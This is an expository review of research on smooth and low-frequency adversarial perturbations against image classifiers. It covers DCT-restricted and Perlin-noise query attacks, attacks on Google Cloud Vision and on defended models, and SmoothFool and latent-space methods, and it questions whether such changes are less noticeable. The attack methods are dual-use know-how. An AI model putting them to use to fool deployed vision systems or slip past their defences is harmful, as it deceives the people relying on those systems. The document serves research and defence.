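# Smooth and Low-Frequency Adversarial Perturbations: Are They Harder to Notice?

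## Perturbation size, spatial frequency and what it means to notice a change

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, meant to make the classifier return a wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for pictures altered in this way. It reported that the changes could be too faint to see, and that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data.

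With the contrast turned up, most adversarial perturbations look like fine grain, similar to television static. Some researchers restrict them to smooth, slowly varying patterns instead, partly because they expect viewers to notice these less. Other researchers find smooth patterns easier to see. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "small", "smooth" and "noticeable" each have several meanings in this literature, and a perturbation can meet one definition of a term but not another.

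### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack of this kind. In a single step, it raises every pixel value with a positive gradient by a fixed amount and lowers every value with a negative gradient by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same sort and pulls the perturbation back within its size limit after each one.

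A query-based attacker cannot see inside the model and can only send it pictures and read the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. If they are only labels, the attacker has to add random noise and keep whatever works. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) put the number of queries needed to fool a ResNet (a common type of network) on ImageNet (a large standard collection of photographs) at 10,000 to 100,000, whereas a white-box attacker may need as few as ten gradients.

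A transfer attack requires no queries to the target. The attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on the fact that one network's adversarial examples often fool another. Papers use "black-box" for both query-based and transfer attacks, which makes results for the two easy to confuse.

### Why unrestricted searches return grain

Goodfellow and colleagues explain part of this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If no value may change by more than ε, the most damaging perturbation moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes far too small to matter individually can add up to a large shift in the output. The sign of each change depends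 only on that value's own weight, so where neighbouring weights alternate in sign, the perturbation does too. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, make the same point about more elaborate attacks, whose optimisation updates each pixel independently unless the attacker adds a term that links them.

The gradient itself is also grainy. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of its fine detail to the operations that shrink the image as it passes through the network. One of these, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient flows back to only one position per block. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the fine detail in the gradient. Fine detail built up similarly in trained and untrained networks, which suggests that a good share of it comes from the architecture rather than from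 training.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses a toy example to show that a gradient can have a regular pattern at the finest possible scale even when the picture is blank. A 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 × 16 picture two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2 × 2 block and +1 at the other three.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that taking the sign of the gradient roughens it further by moving some low-frequency content into high frequencies, even if the attacker has already filtered the gradient.

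Adversarial perturbations tend to look grainy, but this varies with the model's training, dataset and architecture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD against an ordinarily trained model and found perturbations spread evenly over all frequencies. Natural pictures concentrate in the low frequencies, so an even spread looks like grain by comparison. Against a model trained on adversarial examples, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found that attacks favoured high frequencies for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel pictures, but low-to-middle frequencies for ImageNet models. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that convolutional networks are vulnerable to middle and high frequencies, and transformers to low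 and middle ones. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD fooled models that handle images and text together whether it was confined to the low or the high band. Smooth adversarial perturbations therefore exist, but an attacker who wants one has to restrict the attack to low frequencies.

### Measuring size and smoothness

Most digital pictures store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The budget, written ε, is the largest change an experiment allows to any one pixel value, so a budget of 16/255 permits a change of up to 16 steps in either direction. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. Neither measure depends on how the changes are arranged, so shuffling a perturbation's pixels would leave its largest change and its L2 size the same.

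Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats across the picture, measured in cycles per pixel. A pixel grid can hold at most one cycle every two pixels, so *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) gives 112 cycles as the ceiling for a picture 224 pixels wide. For a human viewer, the useful unit is cycles per degree of visual angle, and the value depends on viewing distance. If the 224-pixel picture spans 8 degrees of the visual field, its finest pattern has 14 cycles per degree. At about twice the distance, the same pattern has 28.

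The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of N pixel values x₀, x₁, … as a sum of cosine waves. The amount of wave number k is

gₖ = λₖ · Σₙ xₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N),

where λₖ is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. Low k means slow waves. The transform is reversible and preserves L2 size, and for a whole picture one applies it along the rows and then along the columns. Low-pass filtering means setting the amounts above some cut-off to zero and transforming back. A low-frequency perturbation is one with nothing above a stated cut-off.

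Total variation, a simpler measure of roughness, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. According to *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019), Sharif and colleagues penalised total variation in early attacks to make perturbations easier to realise physically. Printers and cameras both lose sharp differences between adjacent pixels.

Here are three perturbations of a single row of eight pixels, counted in steps of 1/255 of the full range.

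| Perturbation | Values | Largest change | L2 size | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8 | 8 | 22.6 | 112 |
| Half cosine wave | 7.8, 6.7, 4.4, 1.6, −1.6, −4.4, −6.7, −7.8 | 7.8 | 16 | 15.7 |
| Single step | 8, 8, 8, 8, −8, −8, −8, −8 | 8 | 22.6 | 16 |

The alternating row has an L2 norm of √(8 × 64) = √512 ≈ 22.6 and a total variation of 7 × 16 = 112. The half cosine wave falls from 7.8 to −7.8 without rising at any point, so its total variation is just the distance between those two values, about 15.7. The two perturbations have almost the same largest change, but the alternating row is about seven times as rough when measured by total variation.

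The DCT separates them just as clearly. The half cosine wave consists entirely of wave number 1, while 82 per cent of the alternating row's squared size is in wave number 7, the highest available. A low-pass filter that keeps wave numbers 0 to 3 leaves the cosine unchanged and cuts the alternating row's L2 size from 22.6 to 6.3.

The table includes the single step because it is an awkward case. It matches the alternating row exactly in largest change and in L2 size, and nearly matches the cosine in total variation, yet it has a hard edge in the middle. Total variation is the same for a gentle slope and an abrupt jump of the same height, but the DCT reveals the edge, since 18 per cent of the step's squared size lies above wave number 1. Taking the sign of the half cosine wave and multiplying by 8 also produces this step, so it is a small example of the leak into high frequencies that Maiya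 and colleagues describe. "Smooth" and "low-frequency" therefore overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. A smooth perturbation has neighbouring values that differ little, and attackers usually obtain it by blurring or by penalising some measure of roughness.

### Why size limits came to stand for invisibility

The perturbation budget began with a sensible argument about image storage. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that images with 8 bits per value discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation if every change in it is smaller than that. This argument limits the largest single change, and their best-known demonstration set that limit, ε, to the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit encoding. The limit was also convenient because, under it, the sign of the gradient gives the exact best attack on a linear model.

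Budgets then grew. Maiya and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a NeurIPS 2017 competition allowed 16/255. A change of sixteen steps is far coarser than the storage precision, so the original argument no longer covers it. Researchers were left assuming that the limits used in practice are small enough to make every change within them invisible. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) state this assumption openly in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* before disputing it. Guo and colleagues define the attacker's task as minimising the perceptual difference between two pictures, then note that researchers often approximate that difference by L2 size or largest change. The practice continues in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which calls its perturbations imperceptible and constrains only their largest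 change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that a sufficiently small perturbation of any shape is imperceptible. Above that level, they argue, size fails in both directions as a stand-in for what people notice. Hardly anyone would mind a picture being shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures the change is large by every usual measure of size. Pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously damaged. A size limit high enough to allow the harmless shift would therefore also allow obvious damage.

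### Four questions about detection

A change to a picture is visible if a viewer can see it with the original alongside, and noticeable if a viewer can see it in the altered picture alone. It is suspicious if a viewer who notices something takes it as a sign of tampering, and detectable if software can find it. Papers often use the one word "imperceptible" to mean that a change has none of these properties, or that it lacks only some of them.

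The answers can differ widely for the same change, such as a faint shadow added across a wall. The shadow is obvious beside the original image. Without the original, a viewer may well still notice it but think nothing of it, because walls have shadows. Dabouei and colleagues recommend smooth perturbations partly for this reason. They argue that an attacker can pass them off as natural phenomena and can therefore make them much larger, since invisibility matters less. Whether software would flag the shadow depends on what the software measures. Grain of one or two steps in pixel value on a clear sky could easily be invisible to every viewer under any conditions, yet be detected by a program that compares neighbouring pixels.

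Whether it matters that people can tell an altered input from the original depends on the attack. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and they found no compelling example. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture visibly, because the viewers will tolerate it. Someone who plays a disguised command to a voice assistant needs the sound to seem innocent to people in the room, who have no original to compare it with. Less visible changes still help an attacker by improving deniability or delaying discovery. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that whether an observer can tell the two versions apart side by side depends on how long the observer looks and how much they want to find a difference. Zhang and colleagues consider the side-by-side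 comparison uninteresting for a different reason, which is that anyone with both pictures can isolate the difference, and it is then always visible. They ask instead what a person can tell from a single picture.

One view is that smooth perturbations are harder to notice than grain because they resemble the shading already in pictures. The clearest example is Dabouei and colleagues' shadow. The opposing view is that low-frequency patterns are easier to see within the same budget. Sharma and colleagues concluded this from their own examples at 16/255, and the eye's weak response to very fine detail supports it. Zhang and colleagues reject using one frequency range for a whole picture. They favor image-guided smoothness, in which the perturbation is smooth where the picture is smooth and may be rough where the picture is rough, so that texture and edges mask it. These views are partly compatible,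 since a shadow can be easy to see and still arouse no suspicion, but they disagree about whether a viewer with only the altered picture will notice anything.

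## How attacks are restricted to low frequencies, and what the restriction costs

Most researchers who confine attacks to low frequencies want to fool a model with fewer queries, or to fool a model they cannot query at all. Concealment is usually a secondary aim, and few papers test it with viewers. The results are still relevant to concealment because they show how much larger a perturbation has to be when it excludes fine detail.

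### From DCT coefficients to a search direction

Guo and colleagues use the two-dimensional DCT, which turns each colour channel of a d × d picture into a d × d grid of coefficients, with the lowest frequencies at the top left. The attacker picks a ratio r, fills the top-left rd × rd corner of an empty grid with random numbers, leaves the other coefficients at zero and transforms back to get low-frequency noise. For a picture 224 pixels wide and r = 1/8, the corner measures 28 × 28, so the attacker adjusts 2,352 numbers across the three colour channels instead of 150,528. The shortest remaining wave along either axis repeats about every 17 pixels.

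They expected this corner to be a good place to search because most of a photograph's recognisable content lies at low frequencies, a fact that JPEG compression relies on. A network trained to recognise that content plausibly reacts most strongly to changes at those frequencies.

They built low-frequency noise into two existing query-based attacks. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, needs only the model's labels. It starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as pure noise, and moves towards the original. At each step the attacker adds random noise, rescales the result so it is no further from the original than before, and then moves it a little closer. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new picture. If not, the attacker tries again with fresh noise, which uses another query. In the low-frequency version,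 the noise comes from the top-left corner of the DCT grid.

The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), needs the model's scores. The attacker adds many small random patterns to the current picture, one at a time, and records the model's error for each. The average of these patterns, weighted by error, estimates the gradient. If the patterns contain only low frequencies, the estimate does too.

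### How many queries it saves

Against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the boundary attack needed a median of 4,020 queries with ordinary noise and 1,128 with low-frequency noise. Success required a mean squared error below 0.001 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or a root-mean-square change of less than about 8 steps out of 255. For NES, which had to produce one particular wrong label chosen at random, a harder task, low-frequency noise reduced the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

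Part of the boundary attack's reduction in queries comes from a change unrelated to frequency. The original version queries the model twice per step, once after adding the noise and once after moving closer to the original image. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the noise step in their version, which removed one of the two queries. The NES comparison better isolates the effect of frequency, and it shows a 44 per cent reduction in queries. However, it used r = 1/2, which keeps a quarter of the coefficients and allows much finer patterns than r = 1/8.

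For the boundary attack, the best ratio differed from picture to picture. With a high fixed ratio, the perturbation shrank quickly for the first 2,500 steps and then stalled, while a low ratio shrank it more slowly but ended with a small perturbation. Guo and colleagues therefore ran several ratios between 1/4 and 1/32 in parallel on each picture and repeatedly dropped the less successful half of the runs.

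They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. After 1,000 queries they had a perturbation that they judged, from a single picture, to be reasonably unobtrusive. The ordinary boundary attack had not found a small enough one after 8,000.

### What it costs in size

Guo and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model to find out how much larger a low-frequency perturbation has to be. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step they applied the DCT to the gradient and kept only the low-frequency coefficients in the top-left corner.

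| Ratio r | Adjustable numbers | Success rate | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 | Relative to full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full space) | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The last two columns are calculated by taking square roots of the mean squared error. At r = 1/8 the attack still fooled the model on every picture, with a perturbation about 1.6 times as large. In the bottom row, the attack failed on 44 per cent of the pictures. The average perturbation there is no larger than in the row above, but it probably covers only the easier pictures, on which the attack succeeded.

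A linear classifier shows where a cost of this kind comes from. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label as long as g · x + b is positive, where x is the picture, g is the gradient and b is a constant. Let m be the value of this score for the original picture. A perturbation δ changes the label once g · δ falls to −m. For a given L2 size, g · δ is lowest when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to g, so the smallest successful perturbation has L2 size

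m / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the L2 size of the gradient.

Now let the attacker use only a band of low frequencies. Split the gradient into the part inside the band, g_B, and the part outside. The outside part contributes nothing to g · δ, because waves of different frequencies in the DCT are orthogonal. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore m / ‖g_B‖. If the band holds a fraction q of the gradient's energy, meaning that ‖g_B‖² = q‖g‖², the perturbation has to grow by a factor of

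‖g‖ / ‖g_B‖ = 1/√q.

The eight-pixel rows from the previous section give the two extremes. If the gradient were the alternating row, wave numbers 0 to 3 would hold only 7.8 per cent of its energy, and an attacker confined to them would need a perturbation 3.6 times as large as an unrestricted attacker would. The restriction would not increase the perturbation needed if the gradient were the half cosine wave.

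By this formula, the table's 1.6 at r = 1/8 corresponds to q ≈ 0.40, and its 2.4 at r = 1/16 to q ≈ 0.17. These are large shares for such small bands. At r = 1/8 the band contains one coefficient in 64, so a gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would have q = 1/64, and the perturbation would have to be eight times as large. Restricting the attack to the same number of random directions would require about the same increase. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that confining an attack on a linear classifier to a random n-dimensional subspace of an N-dimensional space multiplies the smallest successful perturbation by roughly √(N/n). The gap between 8 and 1.6 suggests that the ResNet-50 was far more sensitive to low-frequency changes than to changes in an average direction. Maiya and colleagues likewise found that attacks on ImageNet models favour low-to-middle frequencies.

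This calculation is only approximate for a real network. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so q changes too, and the Carlini–Wagner attack recomputes the gradient at every step. ImageNet also has 1,000 labels, and the wrong label that is easiest to reach inside the band may not be the easiest to reach overall. The table averages over many pictures, each with its own q, and the attack may stop short of the true minimum. The figure of 0.40 is therefore the share that would produce the measured increase in L2 size if the model were linear, and Guo and colleagues did not measure the share itself. The formula applies only to L2 size, and no equally simple formula exists for a limit on the largest change to any pixel.

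### Why random search gains from a restriction that costs the gradient-holder

In the same linear model, restricting an attack to a frequency band can make perturbations larger and still save queries. With q = 0.40, an attacker who knows the gradient needs a perturbation 1.6 times as large to stay in the band. An attacker without the gradient has to guess directions. A random pattern of L2 size 1 typically moves the score by ‖g_B‖/√n if it is drawn from a band of n coefficients, and by ‖g‖/√N if it is drawn from all N. The first is larger by a factor of √(qN/n), which is about 5 when q = 0.40 and N/n = 64.

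Guo and colleagues tested random noise on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Unrestricted noise fooled the ResNet-50 least often, and noise with r near 1/8 fooled it most often. The linear model correctly predicts that restricting noise to low frequencies helps, but it wrongly predicts that the narrower band at r = 1/16, where it gives a factor of 6.7, would work better than r = 1/8.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, reached a similar result without the DCT. They drew the boundary attack's noise from Perlin noise, which computer-graphics artists use to generate cloudy, natural-looking textures. Shuffling a list of 256 numbers gives a new pattern. Perlin noise has no strict cut-off, but most of its energy is at low frequencies. Brunner and colleagues reasoned that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so independent noise at every pixel doesn't look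 like anything in a photograph. They also argued that the best defences of the time filtered out fine noise.

Their main test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and gave the attack 15,000 queries to get each one classified under a particular wrong label. Ordinary noise succeeded on 33 per cent of them and Perlin noise on 57 per cent. Concentrating the noise on regions where the current picture still differed from the original raised this to 80 per cent, and adding gradients from a substitute model raised it to 85 per cent. An attack counted as successful if the L2 size of its change was at most 25.89, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 13 steps, so a successful change could be far from invisible.

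Brunner and colleagues better isolated the effect of the noise in a cruder experiment, trying up to 1,000 random perturbations per picture against the five strongest models in a 2018 competition. The successful perturbations had a median L2 size of 4.28 with Perlin noise, which is smooth, and 11.15 with ordinary noise. In another demonstration, they made Google Cloud Vision label a person as a bear after 346 queries. They judged the change visible but small enough to fool an unsuspecting person, though they did not ask any viewers.

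Restricting the search is still common in query-based attacks:

- *QEBA* (2020) draws its noise from the low end of the DCT in order to save queries against models that return only labels.
- *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the first few waves in each direction to reduce the number of dimensions.
- *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the low-pass part of a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a coarse version and layers of detail.
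- *AdvSplat* (2026) attacks models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from pictures, and changes only the slowest waves in each block of the picture, again to save queries.

A low-frequency restriction does not always produce a smooth perturbation. In *AdvSplat*, each block contains only low-frequency waves, but the attacker sets their strengths separately for each block, so the perturbation can jump at the border between two blocks.

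Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. When the 2025 paper on consensus-based optimisation re-ran an earlier DCT attack on ImageNet, the attack averaged 2,112 queries with 86.9 per cent success, compared with the published figures of 1,283 queries and 97.8 per cent.

### Low frequencies, or just fewer dimensions?

Restricting an attack to low frequencies both shrinks the search space and selects a particular part of the spectrum, and either change could explain the benefit. To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues used four masks that keep equal numbers of DCT coefficients, in one setting 128 × 128 out of 299 × 299, or 18 per cent. The low mask keeps the top-left square. The high mask keeps coefficients whose wave number exceeds about 270 in at least one direction. The middle mask keeps an L-shaped strip between about 191 and 230, and the random mask keeps rows and columns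 chosen by chance. The middle strip has equal numbers of coefficients on either side, but its frequencies are well above the halfway point, so no mask at this setting isolates the range just above the low band.

They built the masks into the attack that had won the NeurIPS 2017 competition, a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. The budget was 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attacker had to reach a particular one. They applied the mask during the search and again at the end, to remove the frequencies outside the chosen band that the sign step adds. For the same reason, Maiya and colleagues' DCT version of PGD stays strictly inside its band when the limit is on L2 size, but not when it is on the largest change to any pixel.

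The targets included one ordinarily trained network and several defended models, which were trained or given preprocessing to resist adversarial perturbations. One defended model was trained on adversarial examples. Each of the others ran one of the competition's four best preprocessing defences before that adversarially trained model. The defences removed noise with a trained filter, randomly resized and padded the picture, distorted its geometry, or replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

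The low mask beat the other three in every setting, so a smaller search space alone does not explain the benefit. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same pattern of results as the low mask.

The comparison with an unrestricted attack depended on the target:

| Target | Attacker's access | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on adversarial examples | Full | Better after one step; about equal after ten, when any wrong label would do |
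| Same network with preprocessing | Full access to the network but not to the preprocessing | Much better |
| Defended models | Transfer from other models | Much better for any wrong label; neither attack reached a chosen label |
| Ordinarily trained network | Full | Worse |
| Ordinarily trained network | Transfer from other ordinarily trained models | No better |

The defences weakened the unrestricted attack, but the low-frequency attack worked about as well on defended models as on the undefended one. The winning defence, the trained noise filter, gave no additional protection against the low-frequency attack. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these defences depended on perturbations having high frequencies. They left open whether low-frequency perturbations are inherently hard to defend against or whether training on adversarial examples had included too few of them.

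In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) later found the same drawback on undefended models. They built perturbations on one ImageNet network, removed only roughly the highest fifth of frequencies in each direction, and tested them on another network. Even this mild filter lowered the success rate, although the filtered perturbations did better than unfiltered ones after JPEG compression.

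On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack only made it weaker. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a budget of 8/255. Their white-box attack succeeded on 54.6 per cent of pictures with all 32 × 32 frequency coefficients, 46.4 per cent with 16 × 16, and 26.5 per cent with 4 × 4. Over the same range, the success rate of attacks transferred from another adversarially trained model fell from 38.1 to 20.0 per cent. For attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained model, it stayed near 14 per cent, but the target's normal error rate is 12.9 per cent, so those perturbations hardly worked with or without a restriction.

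The 16 × 16 mask keeps a quarter of the coefficients, a larger share than the 18 per cent that was enough on ImageNet. Sharma and colleagues suggest that pictures 32 pixels wide are too small to have a varied spectrum. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reports how far a picture has to move within each DCT band before the predicted label changes. For ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, this distance was nearly the same across the spectrum. Such a network has no especially weak band for an attacker to exploit, and in the linear model each band then holds only its proportional share of the gradient's energy. The two results are only partly comparable because Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, but both suggest that the advantage of low frequencies depends on the pictures and the model.

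### Low-frequency perturbations without a mask

An attacker can also take gradients from a model that already favours low frequencies. Zhang, Yi and colleagues wanted to protect people's photographs from unauthorised face recognition, which requires perturbations that survive websites' compression. They trained the substitute model on adversarial examples, checked that this training produces more low-frequency perturbations, and then ran existing attacks on the model without any filtering.

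The benefit of these perturbations depended on the budget. Zhang, Yi and colleagues tested them on nine face-recognition systems using a standard set of face photographs. With their strongest base attack and a budget of 16/255, the adversarially trained substitute gave a higher success rate than the ordinary one on all nine systems, and on one of them the rate rose from 33.3 to 59.1 per cent. With a budget of 8/255, it gave a lower rate on eight of the nine, and on that same system the rate fell from 11.9 to 9.1 per cent. A weaker base attack benefited from the adversarially trained substitute at both budgets, so the pattern is not general. Still, an attacker may need a large budget before low frequencies help, and a larger budget can make the perturbation easier to see.

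They improved the results by adding a second, more lightly trained substitute that contributed middle frequencies. On the system just mentioned, the combination reached 89.4 per cent at 16/255 and 36.4 per cent at 8/255, so the best perturbations in their tests were not the smoothest.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, make smooth perturbations with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. The attacker encodes the original, then adjusts the code over 150 steps to increase a substitute classifier's error on the decoded picture. At each step the attacker measures this error on several randomly resized and cropped copies, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. Every ten steps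 the attacker also blurs the accumulated change to the code. Small changes to the code tend to become broad, smooth changes in the picture because the decoder learned from natural images.

To check this, Shaar and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the perturbations for 100 pictures, splitting each perturbation into waves much as the DCT does. They averaged the power at each frequency. Power fell more steeply with frequency than it did for the other attacks they compared. The perturbations have no stated cut-off frequency, so they are mostly, but not strictly, low-frequency.

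The attack was designed to transfer to other models. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, it fooled nine models 89.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 83.4 per cent for the best competing attack. The lead was larger on transformers and larger still on defended models, where the attack averaged 70.8 per cent across five defences, compared with 47.9 per cent for the strongest competitor.

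The perturbations were also considerably larger. Shaar and colleagues set a nominal budget of 16/255, but the attack only penalises changes beyond that limit, without preventing them. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255. A root mean square cannot exceed the largest value, so typical perturbations must have exceeded the budget. The best competitor's ratio corresponds to about 11.5/255, and passing a picture through the autoencoder with no attack changes it by about 13/255. When Shaar and colleagues varied the nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255, the success rate stayed between 89.5 and 89.9 per cent, which suggests that the penalty had little effect. Some of the attack's advantage may therefore come from the size of its perturbations, and the published comparison cannot separate this from the effect of smoothness.

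Removing the blurring raised the average success rate from 89.9 to 98.2 per cent, and stronger blurring lowered it. But blurring also made the perturbations smaller, from about 26 steps to 20. Size and smoothness changed together here too, so the lower success rate may not be due to smoothness alone.

The title of *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) can also mislead, because the attack's perturbation contains plenty of high frequencies. The method is called low-frequency because it blurs the original picture. A trained generator then adds a pattern that includes fine texture typical of the label the attacker wants. The high frequencies come from both this texture and the detail that the blur removed. The aim was again to make the attack transfer, in this case with a label the attacker chooses. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei and colleagues) is unusual among these attacks in treating smoothness as a way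 to avoid suspicion.

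## The case that smooth perturbations are less noticeable

A clear sky or a smooth cheek has almost no fine detail, so added grain is easy to see. Both do vary gradually in brightness, because light falls on them unevenly. People who favour smooth perturbations conclude that a gradual change can pass for shading, soft shadow or a slight fault in exposure, and that an attacker can make it larger before a viewer objects.

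Heng, Zhou and Jiang (2018) make a similar argument from human vision in *Harmonic Adversarial Attack Method*. They say that people are very sensitive to edges because the primary visual cortex is devoted to extracting them. Ordinary adversarial perturbations put a tiny edge at almost every pixel, so they should be easy to spot. A perturbation without edges should be able to grow much larger before the picture looks worse.

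The argument combines the claim that viewers do not see a smooth change with the claim that they see it and think it looks natural. Dabouei and colleagues make both claims. Their shadow argument from the first section relies on the change looking natural, but when they discuss their results, they say that smooth perturbations can be larger because they are less perceptible than noisy ones. Testing whether a change looks natural means showing viewers only the altered picture and asking whether anyone has tampered with it.

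### How SmoothFool builds a perturbation

SmoothFool, the attack that Dabouei and colleagues propose, looks for a perturbation r that changes the label, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and is both small in L2 size and low in roughness. They define roughness as

Ω(r) = ‖r − r∗h‖²,

where r∗h is the perturbation after blurring with a filter h. A blur removes fine detail and hardly affects slow changes, so Ω measures how much of the perturbation the blur takes away.

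For example, a light blur could replace each value in the eight-pixel rows from the first section with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, with the row mirrored at its ends. The roughness is then 81 per cent of the squared L2 size for the alternating row, 6 per cent for the single step and 0.1 per cent for the half cosine wave. This measure separates the step from the cosine, which had nearly the same total variation.

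Minimising a perturbation's size and roughness together is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so SmoothFool uses a geometric approximation. It first runs DeepFool, an earlier attack, which takes the original picture x and finds x_p, an approximation of the nearest picture with a different label. SmoothFool then treats the boundary between the two labels as flat near x_p. The boundary's normal w, the direction at right angles to it, is the gradient of the new label's score minus the gradient of the old label's score.

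Moving straight along w would be the shortest way across, but w is grainy. SmoothFool blurs it with a second filter g and moves along g∗w instead. A step of length ρ in that direction reaches the flat boundary when w · ρ(g∗w) = w · (x_p − x), which gives the perturbation

r = [w · (x_p − x) / w · (g∗w)] (g∗w).

If x_p is the nearest point on the boundary, this route is 1/cos θ times as long as the direct one, where θ is the angle between w and g∗w. If a sharp frequency cut-off replaces the blur, the factor is 1/√q, as in the previous section.

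A large step can push some pixels below 0 or above 1. Ordinary clipping would bring each of those pixels back into range separately, which would add the photograph's edges and texture to the perturbation. SmoothFool marks the out-of-range pixels, blurs the marks with g, and subtracts a multiple of the result, so neighbouring pixels change too. It repeats this until every value is in range.

The true boundary is curved, so the picture may still have its old label after the step. In that case, Dabouei and colleagues' SmoothFool runs DeepFool on the altered picture to find a new normal and takes another step, adding up the steps until the label changes. The sum stays fairly smooth if the steps are. After i steps, its roughness is at most i² times that of the roughest step.

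### How much larger the perturbations were

Dabouei and colleagues used Gaussian blurs, whose width is the standard deviation in pixels. The table gives their results when the normal is blurred with width 2 and roughness is measured with a blur of width 1. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits. The last two columns are calculated from the published L2 sizes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

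| Pictures | Roughness as share of squared size, DeepFool | Same, SmoothFool | L2 size, DeepFool | L2 size, SmoothFool | Ratio of sizes | SmoothFool's root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two networks | 51–53% | 6–7% | 1.17–1.23 | 1.76–2.32 | 1.5–1.9 | 16–21 |
| CIFAR-10, two networks | 89–96% | 6–7% | 0.19–0.21 | 1.60 | 7.6–8.4 | 7 |
| ImageNet, five networks | 66–87% | 4–5% | 0.25–0.32 | 0.35–0.58 | 1.1–2.3 | 0.2–0.4 |

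Both attacks fooled the networks on more than 99.9 per cent of pictures. Dabouei and colleagues describe smooth perturbations as only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's. That fits the average for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 8. Part of the gap must come from the pictures' size, because a blur of width 2 is much wider relative to a picture 32 pixels wide than to one 224 pixels wide. DeepFool's CIFAR-10 figures are also odd. Its average roughness is about 0.3, and roughness cannot exceed squared L2 size, so the typical L2 size should be above 0.5, but the reported figure is 0.2. Either a few pictures needed very large perturbations or one of the numbers is wrong.

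The ImageNet perturbations are so small that they provide little evidence about visibility. A typical change of 0.4 steps out of 255 would probably be invisible in any pattern, and so would DeepFool's 0.2. Saving the picture in the usual 8-bit format would round much of either perturbation away.

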